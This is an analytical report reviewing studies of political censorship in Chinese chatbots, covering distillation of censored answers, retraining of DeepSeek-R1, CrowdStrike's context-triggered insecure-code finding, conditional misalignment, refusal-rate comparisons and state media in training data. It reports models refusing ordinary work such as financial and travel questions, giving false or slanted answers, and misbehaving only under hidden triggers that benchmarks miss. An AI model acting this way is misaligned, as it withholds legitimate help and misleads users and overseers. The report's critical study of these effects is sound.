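A developer could pass on much more censorship through distillation. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary reasoning examples and mixed in some of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 of these answers, the new model censored its responses to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan (95.5%). With ten, it censored 82%, and when the researchers replaced those ten answers with a fixed refusal, the figure rose to 98.5%. Distillation itself does not remove censorship, so the low rates in DeepSeek's own distilled models probably reflect what DeepSeek put in the training samples.

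Restrictions on answers about Taiwan also spread to other subjects. As the number of censored samples grew, the model censored more questions about other sensitive Chinese topics. It also began to skip its reasoning on biology, chemistry and physics questions, though the answers were not necessarily wrong. Scores on standard tests changed little. Accuracy on one set of mathematics problems fell from 84.6% without censored samples to 81.2% with 30, while scores on two other tests rose slightly. A company buying the model would not detect the censorship if it checked only these scores.

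### Retraining R1

The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 in early 2025 and released the result as R1 1776. According to eWeek, the company said it could not use R1's reasoning abilities until it had dealt with the model's bias and censorship. Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics and trained the model further on 40,000 prompts about them in several languages.

Perplexity's download page for its retrained model, R1 1776, promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". The company tested the model on more than 1,000 examples, with human reviewers and AI models judging whether answers were evasive or sanitised. This measures whether the model answers directly, and the retraining achieved that, since R1 1776 censored its answers to none of the 10,030 prompts in *R1dacted*.

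The accuracy of R1 1776's answers is less certain. Naseh and colleagues took 600 of the prompts and compared its answers with those the original R1 gave when made to reason. They used two OpenAI models to judge which answer in each pair was more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original's answer in 58% of cases and o3 did so in 62.5%. In one example, R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 rated both claims false.

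The judges were language models, and the researchers were comparing Perplexity's product with their own method, so the percentages should be treated with caution. The error about Qin is more telling because it shows that an answer can still be wrong after the refusal is removed. It exaggerates his role in the democracy movement, a mistake that a reader who distrusts Beijing may be slow to question.

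### When filters stop ordinary work

Political filters can block tasks with no political purpose. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models on questions about company reports. All three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned distiller. The questions were about finance, but the text supplied with them, from the company's annual report, quoted a speech by Xi Jinping.

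Such refusals were rare. Eight Chinese models produced 18 in 23,736 attempts (0.08%), and models from elsewhere produced none. An analyst who follows large Chinese state companies would probably see them more often, because those companies' reports tend to quote political leaders.

The researchers attribute the refusals to content filters, not to the models' weights. Two findings support this explanation. All three DeepSeek models failed on the same questions, and R1 readily summarised censored articles when Naseh and colleagues ran it without filters. The financial study warns that an intermediary between the user and the developer can hide such a filter, and recommends recording how a model was accessed as well as its name.

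When a chatbot refuses to answer, the analyst at least knows that something has gone wrong. It would be more serious if political training made the model's ordinary work worse without any sign of it.

### The CrowdStrike coding study

CrowdStrike's study is the best-known evidence for this kind of effect. The company gave R1 fifty programming tasks covering ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. It ran each task five times under each of 121 system prompts, which produced 30,250 responses. The plain prompt told R1 that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. Others added an organisation, a place or both, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". These details had no bearing on the tasks.

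Another language model rated the security of each response from 1 to 5. A human reviewer scored 85 of the responses separately, and the automated judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

Without any added wording, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable. When the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%. The exact relative increase is 43%:

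(27.2 − 19) ÷ 19 = 0.43

In absolute terms the rise is 8.2 percentage points, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred.

Each wording produced 250 responses (50 tasks, five runs each), so the published rates of 27.2% and 19% correspond to 68 and about 48 vulnerable responses. If all the runs were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two rates would be about 3.8 percentage points, and the gap of 8 points is 2.1 times that. By this rough calculation, if the wording had no effect, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about 3% of the time (a p-value of about 0.03).

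Five answers to the same task tend to resemble each other, so the runs were not fully independent and the evidence is weaker than the p-value alone would indicate. Using the same tasks under both wordings makes the evidence stronger, because it removes some of the random variation. The results for each task would be needed to tell which effect is larger.

A bigger problem is that CrowdStrike compared 120 altered prompts with the plain one. If none of them had any effect, about four would still differ from it this much by chance (120 × 0.034), about two of them in the direction of less secure code. The Bonferroni correction, a common adjustment, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so the p-value would have to fall below 0.0004. That would take about 83 vulnerable responses out of 250, or 33%, and the Tibet result is well below that.

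But CrowdStrike also reports that several added phrases had statistically significant effects, and that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. If these effects were due to chance, they would be no more likely to appear for those subjects than for the American retailers or European carmakers also on the list. Combining all the prompts that mention Tibet would give a much stronger test than any single wording, but CrowdStrike did not publish the rates others would need to run it.

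Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, an article on Lawfare, suspected cherry-picking because CrowdStrike gave a rate for one very specific scenario but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other uses in Tibet. Uren assumed that those rates were less striking. CrowdStrike also gave no rate for an industrial control system with no place named, although its list of contexts included "an industrial control system" and one of the options was to name no place. If R1 also wrote worse code in that case, Tibet would not be the cause.

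CrowdStrike also tested a more elaborate request, asking R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community. R1 produced a working site, but anyone could open its administrator page without logging in. The company repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. When it asked for a football fan club's site instead, the flaws were much milder. CrowdStrike does not say how many times it ran either version, and it built the Uyghur prompt from phrases it already knew to cause trouble.

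CrowdStrike sells security software, so it gains when customers worry about AI-generated code. That is a reason to ask for the full data, though it doesn't make the results false. The company thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. But Uren reports that Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, took the study as proof that the Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal". The experiment doesn't show such an intention.

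### Emergent misalignment and other explanations

CrowdStrike suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas. Political training could have taught R1 to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something negative. When such a word appeared in the system prompt, the association might have affected everything R1 wrote, including code.

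A later paper, *Conditional misalignment* (2026), shows that harmful behaviour can depend on context in this way. Researchers trained several models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. The models seemed well behaved in standard tests but gave more harmful answers when a system prompt mentioned coding, and the rate rose with the share of insecure code in the training mixture. This makes CrowdStrike's explanation more plausible, but in the experiment insecure code led to bad answers on other subjects, whereas CrowdStrike's theory needs political training to lead to insecure code.

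The results for a distilled model are hard to explain if political training caused the weaker code. CrowdStrike says that its findings also held for a 70-billion-weight model trained on R1's answers, and that this model was often even more biased. Yet Naseh and colleagues found that the same model censored only 0.15% of their political prompts. It had inherited almost none of the censorship but had the coding problem at least as badly. The association might have passed to the smaller model without the refusals, but neither study shows that it did.

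Another, simpler possible explanation is that small changes in a prompt can affect the security of code even when they have no political content. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one grammatical part at a time from programming requests and found that phrasing alone influenced how secure the code was. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) studied the same problem in models from China and the United States, with similar results. So some of CrowdStrike's 120 additions would probably have changed R1's code whatever their content. Showing a political effect requires evidence that the sensitive phrases weaken the code's security more than neutral phrases of the same length and form.

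Comparing the model with R1 1776 could test this explanation, because R1 1776 is Perplexity's version of the same model with much of the political training undone. If that training caused the weaker code, the gap should be smaller in R1 1776. CrowdStrike's article does not report this comparison.

### Attempts to repeat the result

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by a researcher writing as gersonkroiz, describes several attempts to reproduce the finding. The first used two of CrowdStrike's triggers and a control, with 20 tasks and five runs of each. gersonkroiz saw no noticeable difference, even with a simpler yes-or-no judgement of each vulnerability. A further attempt used 282 samples from an established security test, which checks code with conventional software instead of a language model, and also found no noticeable effect.

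These failures are weak evidence against CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 responses per trigger, an experiment would detect a real rise from 19% to 27% only just over a quarter of the time. The first attempt also rated 85% of R1's code as vulnerable without a trigger, compared with CrowdStrike's 19%, which left little room for an increase. The two teams evidently used different tasks or standards. gersonkroiz acknowledged having no security background and noted that CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method.

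*What's in America's Code?* (2026), by the defence contractor Booz Allen, is the closest follow-up on newer models. In May 2026, the company tested four Chinese models and one American model, comparing the code they wrote for an unspecified user with the code they wrote for a US government agency.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government user |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | +130% |
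| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (American) | −18% |

This does not replicate CrowdStrike's result, because working for the American government is a different trigger from Tibet or Falun Gong. Booz Allen also tested those subjects but published no vulnerability rates for them. DeepSeek's newer model hardly changed, and Kimi, another Chinese model, performed best overall. A model's country of origin therefore predicts the effect poorly.

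The samples were also small. Because of refusals, Booz Allen could score only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs. Spread evenly over five models and 27 triggers, those runs would come to fewer than eight per combination. Its account of the refusals is inconsistent. Booz Allen writes that the Chinese models refused every request directed against China and accepted the matching request about Russia, but no refusal rate in the accompanying chart exceeds 80%.

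Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, but it calls for a ban on Chinese models in American government and critical infrastructure. It also promotes its own ability to test foreign models. Outside experts interviewed by Fox News disagreed about the study. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London said that the prompts were unnatural and that the published evidence could not support claims about cause. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but thought the difference was probably not that large in practice. Heim considered deliberate sabotage "pretty implausible" and suspected that the flaws were a side effect of political training.

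Booz Allen also told Fox News that its team accessed the Chinese models online, although its report lists locally hosted models among the test conditions. If the main results came from online services, readers cannot separate the effect of the models' weights from that of a hidden system prompt or filter. Heim said that Chinese models may be more prone to bias when people use them online.

Olejnik's objection about unnatural prompts may weaken as models do more work on their own. Programmers have little reason to tell a chatbot who employs them, but Heim pointed out that a coding agent reads existing files, and a licence notice at the top of a file often names the company or agency that owns it. If such details do affect the quality of code, they could do so even when the programmer doesn't mention them.

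## How much do chatbots from censoring states withhold or distort?

Researchers have better evidence that political training changes a model's political answers than that it weakens the code the model writes. The size of the change in political answers is harder to measure. Published censorship rates for DeepSeek's models alone range from 2% to 100%, because the studies asked different questions in different languages and counted different things as censorship.

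### Refusals and errors in nine models

Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in *PNAS Nexus* in February 2026, compared nine models. The four Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, all from 2023, and DeepSeek, from 2025. The five American models were two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

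Each of the 145 questions asked a model to describe a person, event, organisation or policy. The subjects came from three sources: events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually before it blocked the whole Chinese edition in 2015. Pan and Xu asked each model all the questions in 100 separate conversations, changing the order each time. This produced 14,500 answers per model for each language and setting, except for Ernie Bot, which they tested less often and only in Chinese.

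The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know". They rated a response "completely inaccurate" if it left out the key parts of the correct answer. For example, an answer about Gao Yu had to say that she is a journalist who was arrested.

| Model | Refusals in Chinese | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 60% | 8% |
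| DeepSeek | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 32% | About 18% |
| ChatGLM | 10% | 8% |
| American models | 0–2.8% | 6–10% (GPT models only) |

The figure for Ernie Bot's errors is calculated from the regression results in Pan and Xu's supplement, where it is 11.6 points higher than GPT-3.5's.

BaiChuan and ChatGLM look no less accurate than the GPT models, but BaiChuan's low error rate may be misleading because the model refused most questions. If the percentages are shares of all responses, about a fifth of the answers BaiChuan did give were completely inaccurate (8.3 ÷ 39.8). The same calculation gives about a third for DeepSeek.

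Some of the inaccurate answers disputed the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, a Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. Others avoided the subject. An answer about internet censorship left out the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites, and said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. Still others were fabricated. One model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. This answer may be an ordinary mistake, because models also invent facts about subjects they have seen little text about.

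BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, followed by ethnic issues such as the treatment of Uyghurs and Tibetans. It rarely refused questions about Chinese leaders, policies or historical events, and the other Chinese models followed a similar pattern. DeepSeek also refused a harmless request from Pan and Xu for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

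### Could something other than censorship explain the gap?

Pan and Xu found that all the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This suggests that the Chinese models' refusals do not come only from learning from more Chinese text, which has passed through decades of censorship. If they did, most of the gap between Chinese and American models should disappear when the questions are in English.

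The comparison between languages is imperfect because some English questions were blunter than the Chinese ones. One question used the term "June Fourth incident" in Chinese but "Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" in English. Another used "internet commentators" in Chinese but "50 Cent Party", a mocking name for paid pro-government commenters, in English. If blunt wording provokes refusals, it would have raised the English refusal rates and hidden part of the effect of language.

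The gap between Chinese and American models might also exist because Chinese developers had less money and expertise, or customers who wanted different things from a chatbot. To test this, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less-sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, China's charity law and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these, and the gap with the American models narrowed, whereas a weak or generally cautious model should have struggled with these questions too.

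This makes weakness and general caution poor explanations, but it doesn't rule out missing training text. Pan and Xu chose the 30 subjects partly by checking that Baidu's censored search engine had information about them. The training data of a model trained on the Chinese internet would therefore include plenty about these subjects, but perhaps almost nothing about a particular dissident. If the model answered "I do not know", Pan and Xu would count that as a refusal. The gap would then be bias inherited from the training data, even though state censorship had caused it.

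Naseh and colleagues showed that DeepSeek-R1 answered almost all of the censored prompts in full once they made it reason first. It had therefore learned the facts it withheld, so gaps in its training text cannot be the main explanation.

The release dates also fit the idea that regulation affects refusals. The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, and it refused much less than the later Chinese models. But this is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could explain the difference. They say they have not shown that regulation caused the refusals. They observed finished models at one point in time, and those models differed in many ways besides the laws their developers had to follow.

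The exact percentages may not apply to current chatbots, because three of the four Chinese models are from 2023. Refusal rates among the four ranged from 10% to 60%, so the average depends heavily on which models a researcher picks. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models and found that the overall gap between Chinese and American refusal rates also changed with the choice of models. Pan and Xu used APIs, so they did not measure any censorship that the companies' apps add. In manual tests, they found that Ernie Bot sometimes ended a conversation and erased it from the user's history.

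### Answers that a refusal count misses

A model can avoid a subject without refusing to discuss it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* tested DeepSeek-R1 through its API in early 2025 on 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China. The researchers asked the model in Chinese to comment on each topic as a social issue. Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72 (about 11%), the answer contained none of the words in the topic's name, although the model's written reasoning contained at least one. None of the 20 comparison topics, such as global warming and the death of Queen Elizabeth II, produced either result.

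Counting words is a crude way to find censorship, because an answer can discuss a protest without naming it, or name it and then give the government's account. The researchers therefore had an earlier DeepSeek model, V3, write answers from R1's reasoning, and compared them with R1's own. V3's answers more often included words such as "transparency" and "objective". On broad social issues, R1 more often used "innovation" and "enhance", which are common in the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*. Such words are also common in ordinary policy writing, so this is only weak evidence of propaganda.

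The most misleading answers are direct and false. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* that a DeepSeek model claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. In *Guided Intelligence*, a report by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, testers found that developers who built products on Chinese models struggled to remove this kind of steering.

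Researchers who measure slanted answers must decide what counts as a good answer, which is difficult when the facts are in dispute. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* tested 17 models on ten questions about Taiwan, including "Is Taiwan a country?" and "What is the capital of Taiwan?" Its author, Ju-Chun Ko, is a member of Taiwan's parliament. An answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and avoided phrases such as "province of China".

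DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Max failed every question in both Chinese and English, while GPT-5.2 passed every one. MiniMax M2 did best among the six Chinese models, with five passes in Chinese and six in English. But xAI's Grok 3 had the same scores, and the French model Mistral Large 3 did worse, with four passes in Chinese and three in English. A low score therefore does not establish censorship, because it could also come from slanted training text or from an answer that declined to take a side on Taiwan's status.

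Ko also argues that DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi models did worse in English because their developers had deliberately aimed propaganda at foreigners. The evidence for this is weak. The gap was a single question for Qwen 2.5 and Kimi, and four questions for DeepSeek Chat, which passed five in Chinese and one in English. Ko reports DeepSeek Chat's gap as statistically significant (p = 0.046), but the method is unreliable when so few answers differ. An exact test asks how often all four differences would point the same way by chance:

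2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

This is well above the usual 5% threshold. The paper also says that 15 of the 17 models were biased by language, but its results show a difference for only 12.

### An American agency's scores

In September 2025, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek models echoed four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as American models did. CAISI's test used 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

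The absolute numbers were fairly low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports scores of 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for DeepSeek V3.1, compared with 2–3% for the American models. An English-speaking user would have seen only slightly more of these narratives from DeepSeek than from an American chatbot.

In results CAISI published in December 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was about the same as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. CAISI had added questions since September, so the December scores are not comparable with the September ones.

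CAISI decides which statements count as misleading, and it is part of a government that competes with China. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said the DeepSeek evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". This political interest doesn't make the scores wrong, and other researchers have also found more of the official line in Chinese answers than in English ones. But the scores are most convincing where independent tests have produced similar results.

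CAISI's evaluations of newer Chinese models do not include a narrative score. In April, CAISI (2026) assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, software, science, reasoning and mathematics. Its July *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) adds security and safeguards but not political content. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the British AI Security Institute, covers only hacking.

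Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained about the omission in an August letter (Khanna, 2026). Khanna is a political opponent of the administration, but the administration itself had told CAISI, in its AI Action Plan, to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and publish the results "as appropriate".

### Newer Chinese models

In April 2026, CEIAS tested Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5. It asked them the same 40 questions about Taiwan and 36 countries other than China, on subjects ranging from cuisine to political opposition. Anthropic's Claude scored how far each answer drifted from the country in question towards China. For example, when asked how Australia views the current international order, Kimi began with Australia and then praised China's peaceful development under the Communist Party.

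In English, Claude found a serious drift in 551 of the 5,760 answers about countries other than Taiwan, or about 10%. The problem was concentrated in questions about rights, opposition and foreign policy, while answers about food, geography and education were mostly normal. On the ten most sensitive topics, the rates were much higher and usually rose in Chinese:

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
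| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% |
| Qwen 3.5 | About 14% | About 14% |

Qwen's low rate did not extend to Taiwan, where it gave China's official position in 97.5% of its answers. One of these answers, about the national cuisine, began by stating that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China.

CEIAS asked each question only once per language and did not have a panel of people check all the scores. It also used OpenRouter, which passes questions to different hosting companies that may add their own instructions, so the results describe what an OpenRouter user would have seen that month. The scores measure whether China displaced the subject of the question, not whether the answer was accurate.

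The news-rating company NewsGuard looked at accuracy more directly by testing five Chinese chatbots on ten false claims that favour Beijing. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports that when asked about Sandy Cay, a disputed reef in the South China Sea, all five gave the Chinese government's position and ignored the Philippines'. NewsGuard tested ten Western models on only two of the claims. Almost all of these models contradicted both, but two claims are too few to compare error rates fairly.

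The results for DeepSeek show how much depends on what researchers count:

| Study | DeepSeek model | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* | R1 | Errors and blank replies | 2% in Chinese |
| TechRepublic, reporting CAISI's scores | V3.1 | Agreement with misleading Party narratives | 5% in English, 12% in Chinese |
| Pan and Xu | 2025 model | Refusals | 36% in Chinese |
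| CEIAS | V3.2 | Serious drift towards China on ten sensitive topics | 35% in English, 75% in Chinese |
| *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* | R1 | Failed answers about Taiwan | 100% in both |

### Separating political censorship from caution

All major chatbots refuse some requests for safety reasons, and a question about a protest may resemble a request for help with violence. To help distinguish these refusals from censorship, researchers can discard any question that other models classify as unsafe, as Naseh and colleagues did. Researchers can also change one part of a request and see whether the model still refuses.

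Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, removed the potentially harmful request and kept the topic. Their collection, called PSP (politically sensitive prompts), has 3,600 prompts. Half come from tweets censored in Germany, France, India, Turkey and Russia. The other half adapt questions that are sensitive in China to six different countries. For each prompt, GPT-4o picked out the topic and put it into a neutral question: "Can you answer questions about…?" A model that refuses even this is probably reacting to the topic. The researchers then calculated the share of refusals that disappeared:

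1 − (refusal rate on neutral questions ÷ refusal rate on original prompts)

Qwen 2.5 refused 38.7% of the original prompts and 4.8% of the neutral questions, a relative drop of about 88%. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused 25.8% and 11.8%, a drop of only 54%. By this measure, a larger share of the distilled model's refusals were political.

But this result seems to conflict with *R1dacted*, in which the distilled DeepSeek models censored almost none of the prompts about China. The neutral question may have prompted some refusals for reasons unrelated to Chinese censorship. The result for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B is clearly unreliable. Yadav and colleagues report that it refused 27% of the neutral questions, which would make it the most censored of the seven models, but that rate excludes the 87% of its replies that were irrelevant or nonsensical. Outright refusals made up only 3.5% of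 all its replies.

Changing only the country named in a request is a more direct test. A model that is merely cautious should treat a protest in China much like the same protest in a foreign democracy or an invented country. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models, even open-weight ones, were substantially more likely to refuse an otherwise identical request when it concerned China.

Swapping the country in a request is a fair test only if the two requests are equivalent. In an example from Yadav and colleagues, Qwen refused to explain how to undermine the One China principle to strengthen Taiwan's claim to sovereignty, but it helped with challenging the European Union's authority on behalf of France. France is already a sovereign state, so the second request is much less contentious. In the same study, GPT-4o also refused more prompts about China than about the United States. Researchers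 therefore need to run the swap on models from outside China too, to see how much of the difference comes from the wording or from caution about repressive governments.

Liu and colleagues also varied whether a request would help people organise and whether it supported the government. The first made more difference. Chinese models more often refused requests to mobilise people even when the event was peaceful and supported the government, so avoiding violence is unlikely to be the only reason for the refusals. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors left up much criticism of the government but removed posts that could bring people together.

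However, the models were less selective than the censors. They refused 42% of requests that criticised the government but had little potential to start collective action. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers err on the side of refusing because they face penalties for prohibited content. Censors have a reason to leave some criticism online, because the government can learn about local problems from it, but developers get no such benefit.

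*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the newest figures, from July 2026. Its main test measures whether 17 models will write social media posts that spread claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media. As a check, the researchers also requested posts based on accurate claims critical of China and on comparable harmless claims. Compliance was lower for the critical claims than for the harmless ones by 78 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 64 points for Kimi K3 and 55 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A general avoidance of political posts would not explain these gaps, because a model that avoided them all would refuse both kinds.

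Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the only Chinese model without a sharp drop. That may not hold in Chinese, because its predecessor, GLM-5, behaved so differently in the two languages in the CEIAS test. GLM-5.2's result shows that a model's country of origin does not determine how much it withholds, even when developers are subject to the same rules.

### Russia and other censoring states

There is much less evidence about Russian chatbots. The best-known Russian models are YandexGPT, from the technology company Yandex, and GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sberbank. None of the studies above gives a refusal rate or a narrative score for either. Yadav and colleagues used tweets censored in Russia and wrote prompts set there, but none of the seven models they tested was Russian.

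Policy Genome, an organisation that audited six models from different countries, asked each of them seven questions about the war in Ukraine. Underreported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally* reports that the answers in English and Ukrainian were largely accurate, but that several Russian answers from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, endorsed the Kremlin's claims or added misleading details. This suggests that a chatbot subject to one government's laws can repeat another government's line, but it is only weak evidence of how YandexGPT or GigaChat would answer.

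The Chinese results are a poor guide to how models from other censoring states behave. Chinese developers have to pass a test with set refusal rates, yet their models still differ widely. A useful study of Russian models would need to include questions on subjects that Russia censors, in Russian and other languages, and put the same questions to models from elsewhere. The censored tweets that Yadav and colleagues used could supply some subjects for both Russia and Turkey.

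For other censoring states, the available research often does not measure what chatbots withhold or distort. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites a study of 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East, which found that most leaned to the left or centre-left. A model's political leaning does not show whether it would describe a jailed dissident accurately or criticise the government of its developer's home country.

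## Can a state influence chatbots it does not regulate?

China's government cannot order OpenAI or Anthropic to change how their models describe Xi Jinping. But these companies train their models on text from the web, and the Chinese state writes, selects or censors much of the Chinese text there. Models can inherit bias from this text, even if the officials who shaped it were thinking only of human readers. A state may also publish material in the hope that chatbots will repeat it. Researchers have good evidence that unintended influence exists, but they disagree about how well deliberate attempts work.

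Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated unintended influence in *State media control influences large language models*, which *Nature* published in May 2026. They ran six studies, five of them about China. They argue that state control of the media best explains the results as a whole, though they accept that each result alone has other possible explanations.

### State-scripted text in training data

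The researchers first collected what they call state-coordinated media, meaning news text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 530,000 items were newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to central government scripts. Another 199,000 came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. The researchers then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset built from web pages. That part contains about 189 million documents.

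They scored pairs of documents from 0 to 1 based on the five-word sequences they shared, and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. For example, two documents that each contained 500 distinct five-word sequences would match if they shared at least 100. Two research assistants read a sample of pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of these pairs involved copying, either from each other or from a common source, and the other judged that 95% did.

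More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of CulturaX. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3% to 24% matched, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so most of the wording had spread to other parts of the web.

The matching documents outnumbered Chinese-language Wikipedia pages by 41 to one. This comparison is uneven because it includes any page with enough copied state text but only Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers searched for copied wording from both sources, they found 12 times as many matches for state-coordinated media as for Wikipedia.

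The count probably understates the state's influence, since it covers only two of the ways the state shapes the news and leaves out articles that censors removed. It also comes from a public dataset, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers needed another way to find out whether commercial models had learned from the same text.

To test what the models had memorised, they picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases especially typical of state-coordinated media and about as many typical of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and checked whether it produced something close to the other ten. Several GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-media phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases.

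The researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones, so the models had very likely seen them in training rather than completed them by guessing at stock political language. The test doesn't measure how much state text the models were trained on, because models memorise only a small part of their training data. It also doesn't show that the text affected their answers.

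### An experiment with Llama 2

To test for such an effect, Waight and colleagues gave additional pre-training to a version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, with 13 billion weights. It had seen very little Chinese text before. They trained separate copies on three collections:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, on similar topics and from the same years, that the government had not scripted
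- general Chinese web text from CulturaX, without any matches to state-coordinated media

Each copy then received the same post-training in English. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of a Llama 2 model that had received only the post-training. If the extra text had no effect, each model should have given the more favourable answer about half the time.

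After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to China's government almost 80% of the time when the questions were in Chinese. The other two collections also made answers more favourable, but less so, which means the effect cannot come only from training on more Chinese text or more news about the same events.

When the researchers asked "Is China an autocracy?", the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 general web documents answered yes. The copy trained on the same number of unscripted news articles answered no and described a hybrid system. The copy trained on scripted news answered that China was a democratic country.

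This is the only one of the six studies that changed a model's training text and measured the result, so it offers the best evidence of cause. But the conditions favoured a large effect. The news articles came at the end of the model's pre-training, and later text tends to influence models more. In commercial training, state text is scattered through a far larger collection. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1, a newer model, but say they do not know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training.

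The scripted articles also affected answers in other languages. The effect was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, whose writing systems overlap with simplified Chinese, and smaller in Korean. If commercial models learned from state text in a similar way, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English.

### Asking the same question in Chinese and English

Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which answer was originally in Chinese. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer originally in Chinese more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For other questions, the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would produce, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

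The researchers then used AI judges to test more models. The Chinese-language answer was more favourable to China in 69% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 73% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. A check against human ratings produced similar estimates. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States. Patriotism among people who write in Chinese might explain a bias towards China, but it less naturally explains a bias towards two governments friendly with Beijing.

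The pattern also appeared with real people's questions. The researchers used 822 prompts from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi or the Communist Party. About half of the political requests in the ChatGPT collection were for help writing text such as school essays and work documents, so a slant could reach readers who never used the chatbot.

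These comparisons show that answers differ between languages, but not why. Post-training might work differently in Chinese, or a model might tailor its answers to the likely views of a Chinese speaker. The results fit the Llama experiment, but nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-4o without the state text to see whether the difference disappears.

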